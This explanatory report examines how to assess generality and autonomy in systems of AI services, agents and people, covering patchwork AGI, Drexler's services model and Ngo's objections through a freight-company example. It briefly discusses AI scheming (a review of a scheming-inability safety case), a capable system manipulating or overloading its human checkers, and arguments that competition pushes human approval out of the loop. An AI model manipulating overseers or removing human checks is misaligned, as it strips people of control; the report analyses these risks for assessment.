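# Measuring the Generality and Autonomy of Distributed Human-AI Systems for Risk Assessment

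## What is a distributed human-AI system?

A distributed human-AI system is a set of AI components and people whose joint work produces results that none of them produces alone. Many organizations that use AI fit this description. For example, a specialized program might do one step of a job, a general language model another, and employees might do or check the rest. AI risk assessors want to know when such a system amounts to a general agent, one that can handle a wide range of tasks and pursue goals without people directing each step.

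Most AI safety research has treated artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single system that can do any task people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that general capability could instead appear first in a network of agents, none of which is general on its own, and calls this patchwork AGI. To judge whether patchwork AGI has appeared in an organization, an assessor first has to identify which parts of the organization belong to the system.

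### A freight company

A hypothetical freight company runs four AI services. One reads documents, one plans routes, one quotes prices and one writes messages to customers. A program passes work among them. The company also has three employees: a clerk who approves payments, a dispatcher who handles exceptions, and a manager who sets quarterly targets.

In an ordinary job, a furniture maker emails a request to move twelve pallets from Rotterdam to Lyon by Thursday. The document reader extracts the weight, addresses and deadline, and the routing program passes them to the route planner, which returns a route with an estimate of fuel and driver hours. The quoting service turns the estimate into a price, and the messaging service sends the offer. If the customer accepts, a subcontracted driver makes the trip, and the driver's invoice waits in a queue until the clerk approves it. If a strike closes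 the motorway, the routing program has no service that fits the problem, so the job goes to the dispatcher. The manager's target, such as fuller trucks this quarter, becomes a setting in the quoting service.

Each of the four programs is an AI service, an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task using bounded resources and time. The idea comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which proposed that general intelligence could take the form of many such services. The routing program is the orchestrator, the component or person that divides work among the others and combines their results. Tomašev and colleagues give an example from finance, in which an orchestrator has one agent search for market news and filings, another extract figures from the filings and a third analyse the trends, and then itself writes a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

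"Agent" is a looser word. Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook applies it to anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a narrower definition, which requires goal-directed action of growing complexity and impact, across multiple domains, with limited external control. The route planner is an agent by the textbook's definition but hardly one by the paper's, since it works in one domain and waits for a request. A unified agent would be at the far end of this range. It is a single AI system that plans and acts towards goals across many kinds of task, and it could run the whole freight office itself.

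Two more terms, generality and autonomy, matter most in a risk assessment. Generality is the range of tasks, including new ones, that a system can perform to a stated standard. Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human direction or approval. General agency combines generality with the persistent, adaptive pursuit of goals.

### Where the system ends

Whether the freight company's system is general depends on the system boundary, the line an assessor draws between the system and its environment. Safety engineers have long treated this line as a choice. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to finding hazards in engineered systems, calls a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advises putting inside the boundary whatever the designers have some control over. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control the release of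 radioactive material, but not the wind and perhaps not the position of the nearest city, so the analysis concentrates on the release.

If the system includes only the four services and the routing program, it is narrow. It handles ordinary shipments but stops when there is a strike, a damaged load or a customer who offers an unusual form of payment. Counting the three employees as part of the system makes it nearly general, with no change to the software. The dispatcher can find a farmer with an empty barn and store the pallets there overnight, and the manager can read a new regulation, negotiate a lease or hire a fourth employee.

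The same difficulty arises with the company's suppliers, which include a customs broker, a mapping firm and a bank. If the boundary includes them, the system can clear goods and move money; otherwise it can only ask others to do so. The handbook's advice does not fully settle whether to include them, because the company has some control over its broker, whose contract it wrote, but very little over its bank. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a study of how evaluators measure ethical harms from AI, points out that many organizations contribute components to a product built on general-purpose AI. Examining the whole system can show which components evaluators have assessed, where measures are missing, and which organization is responsible for each part.

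The four services might all use the same general language model, bought from one developer and given four sets of instructions. An assessor who counts only the services as configured would find four skills, but the model could also draft contracts or write software if given other instructions and the right tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and the tools attached to it, so they favour regular reappraisal of each deployment. A shared model also makes the system's members harder to count. Tomašev and colleagues regard copies of one base model as easier to coordinate than a human workforce, and such a network could arguably be counted as many agents or as one model running in many places.

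This confusion has already affected a real assessment. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) claiming that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the published case did not specify whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its long-term memory, its tools, its guardrails and the software that runs it. The reviewers also had to infer who would use the model in the "internal deployment" that the case covered. An argument that a language model alone cannot scheme may not hold for the same model with long-term memory and tools.

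A system's boundary can rightly include both people and their tools. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) treats an airliner's cockpit, including its pilots and instruments, as a single system. Before landing, a crew must slow the aircraft in stages and extend the flaps at the right speed for each stage. These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew read the weight from a gauge, turn to the card for that weight in a booklet, post the card where both pilots can see it, and slide markers around the airspeed dials to match. For an MD-80 at 122,000 pounds, the card gives 227 knots as the lowest safe manoeuvring speed with flaps and slats retracted, and 128 knots for landing with the flaps at 40 degrees. The cards and markers hold most of this memory, so a test of either pilot's recall would miss it. The cockpit is still a narrow system, which shows that a system can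 have abilities that no single member has without being close to general.

### Competence, breadth and independence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AGI, distinguishes three properties that discussions of AGI often conflate: intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), generality (breadth and adaptability) and autonomy (independence of action). Aguirre considers the danger greatest when all three are high. In early 2025, the essay described this combination as still unique to humans.

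Competence, breadth and independence can each occur more or less without the others. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely competent at that one task but takes no action in the world. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of 2022, had breadth because it could translate, advise and write code, but it needed a person to start each task and check the facts. A script at the freight company that emailed every customer with an overdue invoice at six each morning would have only independence. It would send the messages without anyone's approval, but it could not distinguish customers who forgot to pay from those who were bankrupt.

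Real products usually mix the properties unevenly. On scales from 0 to 5, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Waymo's self-driving car a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, and gave ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. A single score for how "advanced" each system was would have hidden that the car was more autonomous but less general. These ratings are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgements of systems that are now old, and each system was a single product.

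Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without *external* direction or control, so under their definition a distributed system's autonomy depends on where its boundary is drawn. If the freight company's employees are outside the boundary, the manager's targets and the clerk's approvals are external control, and the software has modest autonomy. If the employees are inside, their direction is internal, and the company looks both general and highly autonomous, even though the same people are giving the same orders. The definition of autonomy given earlier avoids this result by counting human direction and approval on either side of the boundary.

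### Why evaluators test one model at a time

AI evaluators seldom draw the boundary as widely as Hutchins did. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, a critique of the assumptions behind definitions of AGI, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call this narrower view individualism and distinguish two forms. Ontological individualism is the view that the kind of thing that can be intelligent is an individual person or machine. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, accordingly measure a single model. Methodological individualism is the practice of testing a machine alone, with no other agents around it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see a parallel in psychometrics, the measurement of human mental abilities, which also compares individuals.

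There are practical reasons to evaluate models on their own. Any laboratory with access to a model can run the same questions on it and compare the scores, but it can't bring in a freight office and its dispatcher to test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that measuring intelligence in its social setting may be harder to do and may make systems from different settings hard to compare. With a single model, the developer also has an obvious place to intervene. Tomašev and colleagues grant that if AGI arrived as one system from one institution, that institution could test it, characterise its alignment and add safeguards.

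The drawback is that what is tested differs from what is deployed. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations examine isolated prompts and responses and ignore who is using the system and for what. The difference exists even before colleagues or workflows are involved. Benchmarks typically reach a model through a programming interface that ordinary users rarely use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit of AI models, found that access to search affected their output and that accuracy scores alone missed significant differences.

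In the freight company, an assessor could test all four services separately, find that each one passes, and still miss a risk entirely. The document reader passes because it copies bank details accurately from invoices, and the messaging service passes because it confirms changes that suppliers ask for. A fraudster could then email a new account number in a real driver's name, receive a confirmation, and send a matching invoice, and both services would have done what their tests rewarded.

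Single-model testing could also lead investigators to blame the wrong part of the system. Suppose the clerk approves the fraudulent invoice and the company pays it. An investigator who has only the models' test scores will look for a fault in the document reader. But the clerk may face 300 approvals a day because the manager's quarterly target rewards fast payment, in which case a better document reader might not stop the losses. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) describes how evaluators who don't first specify the setting can mistake the effects of workflow, incentives or the way people and software interact for model performance.

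How often this happens is unclear. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that many recent unexpected harms from AI "arguably" came from tests that ignored the social environment. They support this with citations but don't measure how many of those harms a wider test would have caught.

### The opposite error

Widening the boundary can also mislead an assessor, because almost any large firm looks like a general intelligence once its staff are included. Some writers accept that conclusion or a similar one. Kuipers (2012) held that corporations are artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an argument that bureaucracies and markets are forms of "artificial" intelligence. Aguirre does not set out to support this view, but defines full AGI in a way that does. The definition requires top expert performance on essentially all cognitive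 tasks, which Aguirre says no human achieves but a large collection of experts would. Big universities were already closer to that threshold than any person long before anyone trained a neural network.

But such a firm gets both its breadth and its limits from its people. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says that corporations far outdo any individual on work that splits into many parallel, human-sized pieces, but calls them superintelligent only in a limited sense. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that a corporation cannot rewrite its basic algorithms, because it runs on human brains, and that it has no basic speed advantage over its members. We therefore learn little about the risks of machines that work at machine speed or redesign themselves from the fact that a company with a resourceful dispatcher can cope with a strike.

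Tomašev and colleagues write that human participation arguably "trivializes" patchwork AGI, their own hypothesis, because a network that includes a person may reach general capability easily. They therefore ask how wide the human role is and who sets the objectives. They would still count a system as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the AI collective sets the goals, coordinates the work and gives people only narrow specialist or physical tasks. The freight company fails this test because its manager chooses the targets and its dispatcher handles everything unfamiliar. A company would meet the condition about human roles if its software set the targets and handled the unfamiliar while three people inspected pallets and signed for deliveries, but it would still have to show breadth well beyond freight.

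One kind of company can gradually turn into the other, and Tomašev and colleagues expect that there may be no clear moment when patchwork AGI arrives. Suppose the freight company hands the dispatcher's work to software one type of exception at a time, starting with strikes in March, then damaged loads in May and customs disputes in the autumn. In December the company can handle the same tasks as in January. An assessor who measured only the breadth of the whole company, employees included, would record no change over the year, even though software had taken over most of the work that made the company general.

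## Can many narrow services add up to general intelligence?

When the freight company moved the handling of strikes, damaged loads and customs disputes from its dispatcher to software, somebody had to build the software each time. Drexler argues that AI services could build it too. If they could produce a new service for any task that people asked for, the collection would be generally intelligent, even if no single service was.

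### Services that build services

AI research and development consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and consulting customers, and none of them requires competence at everything. If advances in AI let people gradually automate every human task, people can also automate the AI development work they still do themselves. Drexler treats this premise as a hypothesis and doesn't defend it, so anyone who thinks people won't be able to automate some human tasks can reject the argument.

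By 2017, automated searches had found better training methods and better designs for neural networks. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected this to continue for some time. *From AGI to ASI* describes AI as having only just begun to automate AI research.

The freight company's dispatcher might ask for a program that handles motorway strikes. One service would prompt the dispatcher to specify what a good outcome looks like and which costs matter. Another would propose designs, perhaps including an extension of the route planner. A third would train the new program on records of past strikes, and a fourth would try to make it fail on strikes absent from those records. The dispatcher would approve a version, and a monitoring service would collect complaints for the next upgrade. The company would gain a new ability without any of the services altering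 itself.

In Drexler's account of AI progress, stable programs build other stable programs. Development services also build and improve one another, so the process forms a loop. This differs from an older picture of runaway progress, in which a single machine keeps rewriting itself to become more intelligent. The finished strike program doesn't need any equipment for developing AI, and testers can examine it before release because it will not change afterwards. Developing programs centrally also lets a developer pool experience. In Drexler's example, a self-driving car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete with cars whose maker learned from a whole fleet.

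### Why the ability to add abilities counts as general

Drexler points out that we call children intelligent for how well they learn and experts intelligent for what they can do. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a model and then releasing a fixed version.

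Drexler holds that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. When people build AI to serve them, each capability is a potential service. A system that can develop any new service on request therefore has general intelligence, wherever in the system the learning happens. Drexler calls this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS), and explained in a 2018 talk that "comprehensive" has the same role in CAIS as "general" has in AGI.

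The definition sets no time limit. If the freight company can get a strike-handling program built in three weeks, it has the open-ended ability that Drexler describes, but the program would come too late for the pallets due in Lyon on Thursday. The dispatcher can find a barn for them the same afternoon. An assessor would have to say how quickly a system must cope with an unfamiliar task to count as general.

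Drexler allows for such delays in a model of how services could cover the full range of tasks. Every possible task is a point in a space with many dimensions, and similar tasks lie close together. A service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor, and a broader service covers a larger region. To find the right service, software could turn each request into a vector (a list of numbers), as neural networks already do with images and sentences. It could then compare the request with each service by cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and close to 0 for most random pairs in a space with many dimensions. The vector for a request to move pallets to Lyon would be close to the route planner's, so the software would send the request to the route planner.

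A task might fall outside what any existing service can do. In that case a slower system would train a new service to handle it. If that failed, a still slower and more expensive system could search for new network designs, training methods and data. The narrowness of each service therefore doesn't limit the range of tasks they can cover together.

Part of the evidence for this model is the speed of search. Drexler cites a 2017 algorithm that could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. Alibaba used it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. But the service nearest to a request may still be unable to do the job. For example, the software might match a port strike to a service that handles motorway strikes, when the shipment needs a different ship rather than a different road.

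Drexler also cites a 2017 translation system that learned to divide its own labour. A managing component sent each sentence fragment to a few of several thousand small networks. These had no assigned specialities, but during training they came to handle different features of grammar and meaning. Drexler infers that a complex task still has separate parts when a single opaque system performs it, although they are harder to see. However, the example is better evidence for division of labour than for separate services, because all the specialised networks were part of one trained model.

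### Agents as one product among many

Drexler disputes two reasons people give for expecting general agents. The first is that self-improving AI will almost unavoidably become a general agent. He replies that services can improve AI without any service improving itself. The second is that general agents would be uniquely valuable. He argues that customers want results, such as a spacecraft design or a proof, and that development services could provide whatever is needed to produce them.

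Sometimes an agent would be the best way to produce a result. If the freight company wanted software to negotiate with warehouses, the development services could build an agent with a fixed budget and deadline. The agent would be a product of the system and would have no part in running it.

Drexler also argues that, before an AI could improve itself into something dangerous, it would have to be good at AI development. Its developers could use that skill to speed up their ordinary research, and would have little reason to confine it to one self-modifying system. Drexler concludes that general agents offer "no compelling value" over services. The AI researcher Richard Ngo and others dispute this conclusion.

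Drexler's claim is about what people need, not what they will do. Many people want to build AGI, and good development services would make it easier, so he thinks someone will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it. The same services could also help people who want to do harm, or make products more addictive.

An assessor who tests only how a system responds to requests might not be able to tell a complete set of services from a general agent. Drexler's model includes a service that coordinates the others and presents them through a single interface. A customer would type a request and see only the result, as with a well-behaved agent.

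### Rational parts without a rational whole

According to Drexler, people who discussed AI safety informally had widely assumed that a system of rational agents would act as a single agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* disputes this, beginning with what "rational" means. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it gave each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

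The conditions for rationality are easy to meet. An agent that never acts meets them, and so does one that values all outcomes equally. An agent that acts only once can't be inconsistent. A translation program could use vast knowledge of the world and still do nothing but translate text. So a service can be rational and highly intelligent without any ambitions about the future of the world.

Combining several rational agents raises a further problem, since there is no standard way to add up their utilities. Game theory also shows that rational agents can settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Suppose the document reader and the route planner share a server, and the company rewards each only for its own speed. If both reserve a little computing time, each finishes in two seconds. If only one reserves more, it finishes in one second and the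 other takes four. If both reserve more, they slow each other down and each takes three seconds. Each service is faster if it reserves more, whatever the other does, so both do so and take three seconds instead of two.

Each service is faster if it reserves extra, whatever the other does. So both reserve extra and take three seconds, when they could have taken two. No utility function that counts a gain for both services as a gain for the system would rank this outcome highest. The pair therefore doesn't act like one sensible agent, even though each service is rational.

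A customer may even want services to work against each other, with one proposing a plan and another looking for its flaws. The customer can consult either one, and we overlook that choice if we treat the two as a single agent. Drexler also argues that designers can prevent services from adapting to one another by fixing each service's function, which leaves them unable to negotiate.

A system of rational agents therefore need not have a goal of its own, but a particular system still might, and Drexler leaves open when agent-like behaviour might emerge. Capable agents evolved from simpler creatures without anyone intending it, and Drexler sees "no bright line" between agents and non-agents. Connected services could develop risky behaviour that nobody planned, so Drexler calls for research on which kinds of system might do this and how to design against it.

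At the freight company, the routing program might keep whichever settings brought in the most money last month. After a few years, the company's software could be steering customers towards expensive contracts and making it hard for them to leave, although no service was given that task. The company's owners might also want growth without limit. Drexler acknowledges that human organizations may eagerly pursue power and resources while using AI services that do not. An assessor therefore can't infer the goals of the whole from the limits on each service. Philosophers who study voting and group judgement have also asked when a group has goals at all.

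### What language models changed

*Reframing Superintelligence* came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler found it "difficult to imagine" what it would mean for a single system to generalize across the full range of human knowledge, but language models soon made this much easier.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) criticizes the 2019 report for neglecting foundation models, which are large models that developers train broadly and then adapt to many uses. It says the report gave the general impression that people would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, though it allows that Drexler may not have intended this. The report did suggest adapting a network already trained on a similar task, but it did not give a central role to one broad model that nearly all the services might share.

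Drexler largely accepted the point in 2023. In the report, he had envisioned specialized systems for specialized services, but a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialization easier, because developers can adapt one model to many roles through further training or written instructions.

Language models also weakened two of the report's arguments. Drexler had argued that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, but language models showed that one system could have broad abilities. General agents also looked easier to build than before. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of people, and Drexler warned that it could readily act out the worst kinds of agent. He still thought the services model fitted reality well and knew of no persuasive argument for powerful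 unified agents, but he expected developers to build them.

*Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) gives general models the role of understanding requests, keeping track of context and directing specialized systems. One example is Biomni, a research system from Stanford in which a language model coordinates 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

The essay also makes an economic case for specialists. The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) multiplied by the amount of training data. Developers get the best results by increasing the data in proportion to the parameters, so the computation grows with the square of the model's size. The computation needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion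 each. The 100 models would have 10 times as many parameters in total as the large one, and the 10,000 models would have 100 times as many.

These totals probably make the specialists look better than they are, since each would use some of its parameters to learn the same grammar and common facts. They also leave out the work of experts who choose the training data and check the results, the time and computation needed to make separate members work together, and the errors that result from combining them. Drexler concedes that the difficulty of coordination had held specialization back, but expects it to decrease as AI takes over more of the work.

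The evidence for how fast companies are adopting such systems is thin. Drexler's note on the subject is a summary that Anthropic's model Claude wrote from an AI-generated research report. Drexler did not check it, and asks readers to trust the overall trend but not to cite the details as facts.

Around the start of 2026, Drexler brought these ideas together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which treats intelligence as a resource rather than an entity. People could organize AI as they organize large projects. Several systems would propose competing plans, people would choose among them with advice from other systems, and specialized services would carry out bounded tasks under monitoring. Drexler accepts that developers may also build unified agents, but denies that high capability requires them.

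The newsletter Import AI (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of services. His prediction matches the way many people use AI, but it describes the technology less accurately, since one general model can supply many of the services.

### How a patchwork might form

The patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues builds on Drexler's model, but it holds that general intelligence could emerge without anyone planning it. Agents in a network could pass each task to whichever agent had the most skill or the right tools. If no agent could do a task alone, they could divide it, restate it or work on it together. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report, in which the trend analysis goes to an agent that can run code.

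Agents built on the same language model can differ in their skills if developers give them different scaffolding, meaning the instructions, tools and control software that turn a model into a working agent. Scaffolding that suits one field may make an agent worse at other tasks. Many companies, each building for its own field, could therefore produce agents with complementary skills without coordinating.

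Tomašev and colleagues also expect specialists to stay in use because they are cheap. A company has little reason to pay for the most capable model when a cheaper one does the job well enough. They think specialists might remain slightly cheaper even if the price of the best models fell a lot.

Falling prices could still weaken this argument. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. Suppose a job costs a dollar with a general model and ten cents with a specialist, so the specialist saves 90 cents per job. If both prices fall fourfold a year, after two years it saves less than six cents per job, which might not cover the cost of building and maintaining it unless the company has a great many such jobs.

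How quickly a patchwork could form also depends on how hard it is to connect the agents. Fifty agents might need 1,225 separate connections for every pair to work together, unless they all support a common standard. Tomašev and colleagues point to two such standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, and suggest that their spread could matter as much as improvements in the agents.

Businesses would also have to reorganize. When companies adopted electricity and earlier information technology, they spent heavily on reorganizing, and measured productivity fell before it rose. If agents remain expensive to introduce, Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse and general capability to come later. If the cost falls close to zero, the network could grow faster than people can build safeguards for it.

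General capability could build up slowly as agents gain skills, or it could appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Suppose the freight company's routing program has access to hundreds of outside agents but can use only four services. A new version can break unfamiliar problems into parts. When a strike comes, it asks one agent to find storage, another to check the insurance and a third to negotiate the price. The company can now handle many more kinds of problem, although no other component has changed.

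Testing the new orchestrator alone might not reveal this change. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler warns that a model with minimal capabilities could direct enormous AI resources. Tomašev and colleagues add that a patchwork of agents might not need a central orchestrator, because the agents could find one another in directories or buy each other's skills. These routes to general capability are still hypothetical.

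The hypothesis also assumes that single agents lack abilities that other agents can supply. Tomašev and colleagues note that most models could manage only software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. That figure soon became outdated. *From AGI to ASI* reports that AI recently translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. As agents improve, they need less help from a network, but the network's members also become more capable.

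People can fill gaps that have little to do with intelligence. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues suggested that people might supply legal standing, established trust or a physical body, perhaps without knowing what the wider system was doing. The freight company's software might find the farmer's barn, but someone with legal authority has to sign the lease, the farmer may agree only because he knows the dispatcher, and a driver has to unload the pallets. A test of reasoning would not measure these contributions, even though the company needs all three to store the pallets there.

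### Large organizations as a yardstick

*From AGI to ASI* examines what happens after AGI. It uses "AGI" for a system about as capable as a median person at most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. As a rough standard, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and work perhaps ten times faster than they do.

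The experts in this comparison may use only the technology of 2010. Otherwise they could build an ASI and ask it for the answer, and no machine could pass. The very high bar also avoids difficult questions about what counts as an individual or a collective, since a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

These definitions are inspired by the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving more weight to simpler ones. Because only performance counts, the measure could in principle apply to one machine or to a million cooperating copies. But nobody can calculate it exactly, and *From AGI to ASI* uses it only to support an informal scale.

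The paper also considers defining an ASI as a system whose performance would stay virtually the same if a large group of people were added to it. This standard could be much harder to meet, because people might continue to improve the results of a very capable machine for a long time. The paper doesn't adopt it, partly because it could suggest that people had become obsolete, when they would still be needed to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

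The paper describes four routes from AGI to ASI, several of which could happen at once: larger versions of existing systems, new kinds of AI, AI that improves AI, and large collectives of AI agents. Digital agents have advantages over human employees because a developer can copy an agent along with everything it has learned, and similar agents can share what they learn directly. A collective might consist of nearly identical agents that cooperate closely, or of very different specialists that trade in a market.

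Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork hypothesis concerns whether agents below the level of AGI could reach it together. *From AGI to ASI* examines whether systems that have already reached AGI could go much further as a group. Even if they could, that would not show that narrow services can become general. A freight network could also be general enough to worry an assessor long before it could outperform an entire research field.

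### Planned services and unplanned patchworks

Drexler agrees with Tomašev and colleagues that general capability need not come from a single agent, but they expect different amounts of control over how it arises. In Drexler's model, people ask for services with bounded tasks, and human or automated developers build and test them. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, a patchwork could form across many companies, each of which knows only its own agents. They consider this case especially important because people who don't know they are building such a system would have no chance to add safeguards, unlike people who deliberately build a modular AGI.

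Drexler is also more confident that people will stay in charge. Companies and armies may let AI make decisions that have to be fast, but Drexler expects leaders to keep making strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed and AI can offer options to choose from. Tomašev and colleagues would require people to check actions that affect the outside world, but warn that a highly capable system could manipulate those people or give them too much to check.

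At the freight company, an assessor who followed Drexler would ask which new services the company could get built and how quickly. One looking for a patchwork would also have to find out which outside agents the company's software could reach. That could change without any decision by the company, for example if its customs broker connected a new agent or its software supplier released a better orchestrator. The manager might first learn of the change when the software resolved a strike that the dispatcher had expected to handle.

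## Why might a unified agent do better than a system of services?

Richard Ngo discussed the ideas in *Reframing Superintelligence* with Drexler several times before it came out. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) is sympathetic to the claim that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But Ngo thought the first strongly superhuman general system would probably be a unified agent, and that such agents would eventually overtake any collection of services.

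Ngo's main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. If the freight company's quoting service only prices routes, testers can check it easily, but someone else has to decide what to do when a customer offers to pay in warehouse space. A quoting service that could handle any bargain would have to understand contracts, people and the company's finances, and testers would find its behavior much harder to predict.

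The two sides also start from different precedents. Ngo points out that our only example of general intelligence is humans, who are individuals pursuing open-ended goals. Drexler starts from the history of technology, in which research has yielded many separate products. Neither precedent is strong evidence, because people did not evolve to serve customers, and no earlier technology could do everything people do.

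### Tasks that do not divide cleanly

Ngo's example of a task that is hard to divide was writing the comments on Drexler's ideas. This required an overall impression of those ideas, which came from conversations, reading and background knowledge and kept changing during the writing. Ngo could not see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that wrote essays.

The freight company might have the same trouble with a large customer who threatens to leave after two late deliveries. The best response could be a discount, a different route or a visit from the manager, and the value of each depends on the others. A quoting service that doesn't know why the customer is angry might offer a discount when the customer only wants reliable deliveries.

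Critics suspect that people divide large jobs mainly because nobody can keep a whole job in mind. If so, a machine with a larger memory might do better by not dividing them. Drexler replies that most complex tasks contain subtasks that hardly interact. Organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, for example, probably need few direct links between them, and he thinks this is due to the subjects themselves rather than to human minds.

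Standard AI tests provide little evidence about which side is right. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three benchmarks of digital work and found their tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. It concluded that high scores would not mean AI could automate a whole profession. Such tests mostly leave out the work of connecting one task to the next, where a unified agent would have its advantage.

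### Skills that many tasks share

People use much the same memory, language and reasoning for nearly everything they do. Ngo argues that if many services need the same faculties, merging them into one system would be more efficient. It would be better still if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as a person does, because nobody would have to retrain it. Such a system would look more like the AGI that safety researchers worry about than like a service.

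The 2023 criticism that Drexler had neglected foundation models included a calculation, with invented numbers, that illustrates the saving. Suppose automating any one task separately costs $1 trillion. Ten tasks would cost $10 trillion, so companies would start with the most profitable and work slowly through the rest. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Automation could therefore come in one large jump once a general model exists. Few companies could afford to build such a model, and its flaws could spread to products throughout the economy.

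Specialist models remain cheaper to run, but a developer can make one from a general model, for example by adapting it to translation and then compressing it to keep only what translation needs. Running a company might require all of the general model's breadth. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which uses a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, reports that many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models. This supports using cheaper models, but those models can still be general.

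### Connections learned in training

Engineers can decide what each part of a system does and what it passes to the next, or they can train the whole system at once and let training determine its internal structure (end-to-end training). Ngo noted in 2019 that end-to-end training was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks, and attributed this to people not understanding the best cognitive structures well enough to design them.

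For example, the freight company's document reader passes the route planner a form with the weight, addresses and deadline. A customer may hint in an email that the Thursday deadline is flexible, but the form has no field for this. A system trained as a whole could learn to use the hint if that led to better routes.

Ngo argues that a unified agent could have parts too, but that parts with roles and connections people can understand would perform worse than parts without this restriction. In Drexler's model, each service must perform a known task. Without that condition, Ngo says, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be as unsafe as any other agent.

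Drexler replied that whatever joins skills inside one agent could also join services. Services can exchange vectors instead of words, and developers can jointly train services that often work together. But the more closely developers join the services, the harder it is for people to see what information the services exchange. The system may then perform as well as a unified agent but lose much of the transparency that made separate services attractive.

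Another view in the debate over Drexler's report is that which approach works better depends on scale. When data, computing power and model size are limited, a system with designed parts usually performs better. Beyond a certain scale, which is larger for harder tasks, a single trained system does better on tasks like those in its training, though the designed system may still handle unfamiliar ones better. On this view, combinations of services would always handle the most complex tasks AI can do. Single models would later take over those tasks, while people built new combinations for harder ones.

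### People as the slowest step

Ngo argues that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another's execution of it. The narrow systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

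The essayist Gwern makes a more general version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI, such as a navigation app, gives people information and leaves them to act, while an agent AI, such as a self-driving car, acts by itself. Gwern argues that competition favours agents because customers want directions only as a means of reaching their destination.

Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law. Under this law, if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose a job at the freight company takes an hour, of which the software takes 54 minutes and the clerk's approval takes 6. Software that is ten times faster cuts the total to 11.4 minutes, more than half of which is now the clerk's approval. Even instant software could not bring the total below six minutes. As the software gets faster,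 removing the approval would therefore save the company a larger share of the total time.

Advanced chess, in which people and programs play as teams, shows how the human role can shrink. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the play to the program and chose among its suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

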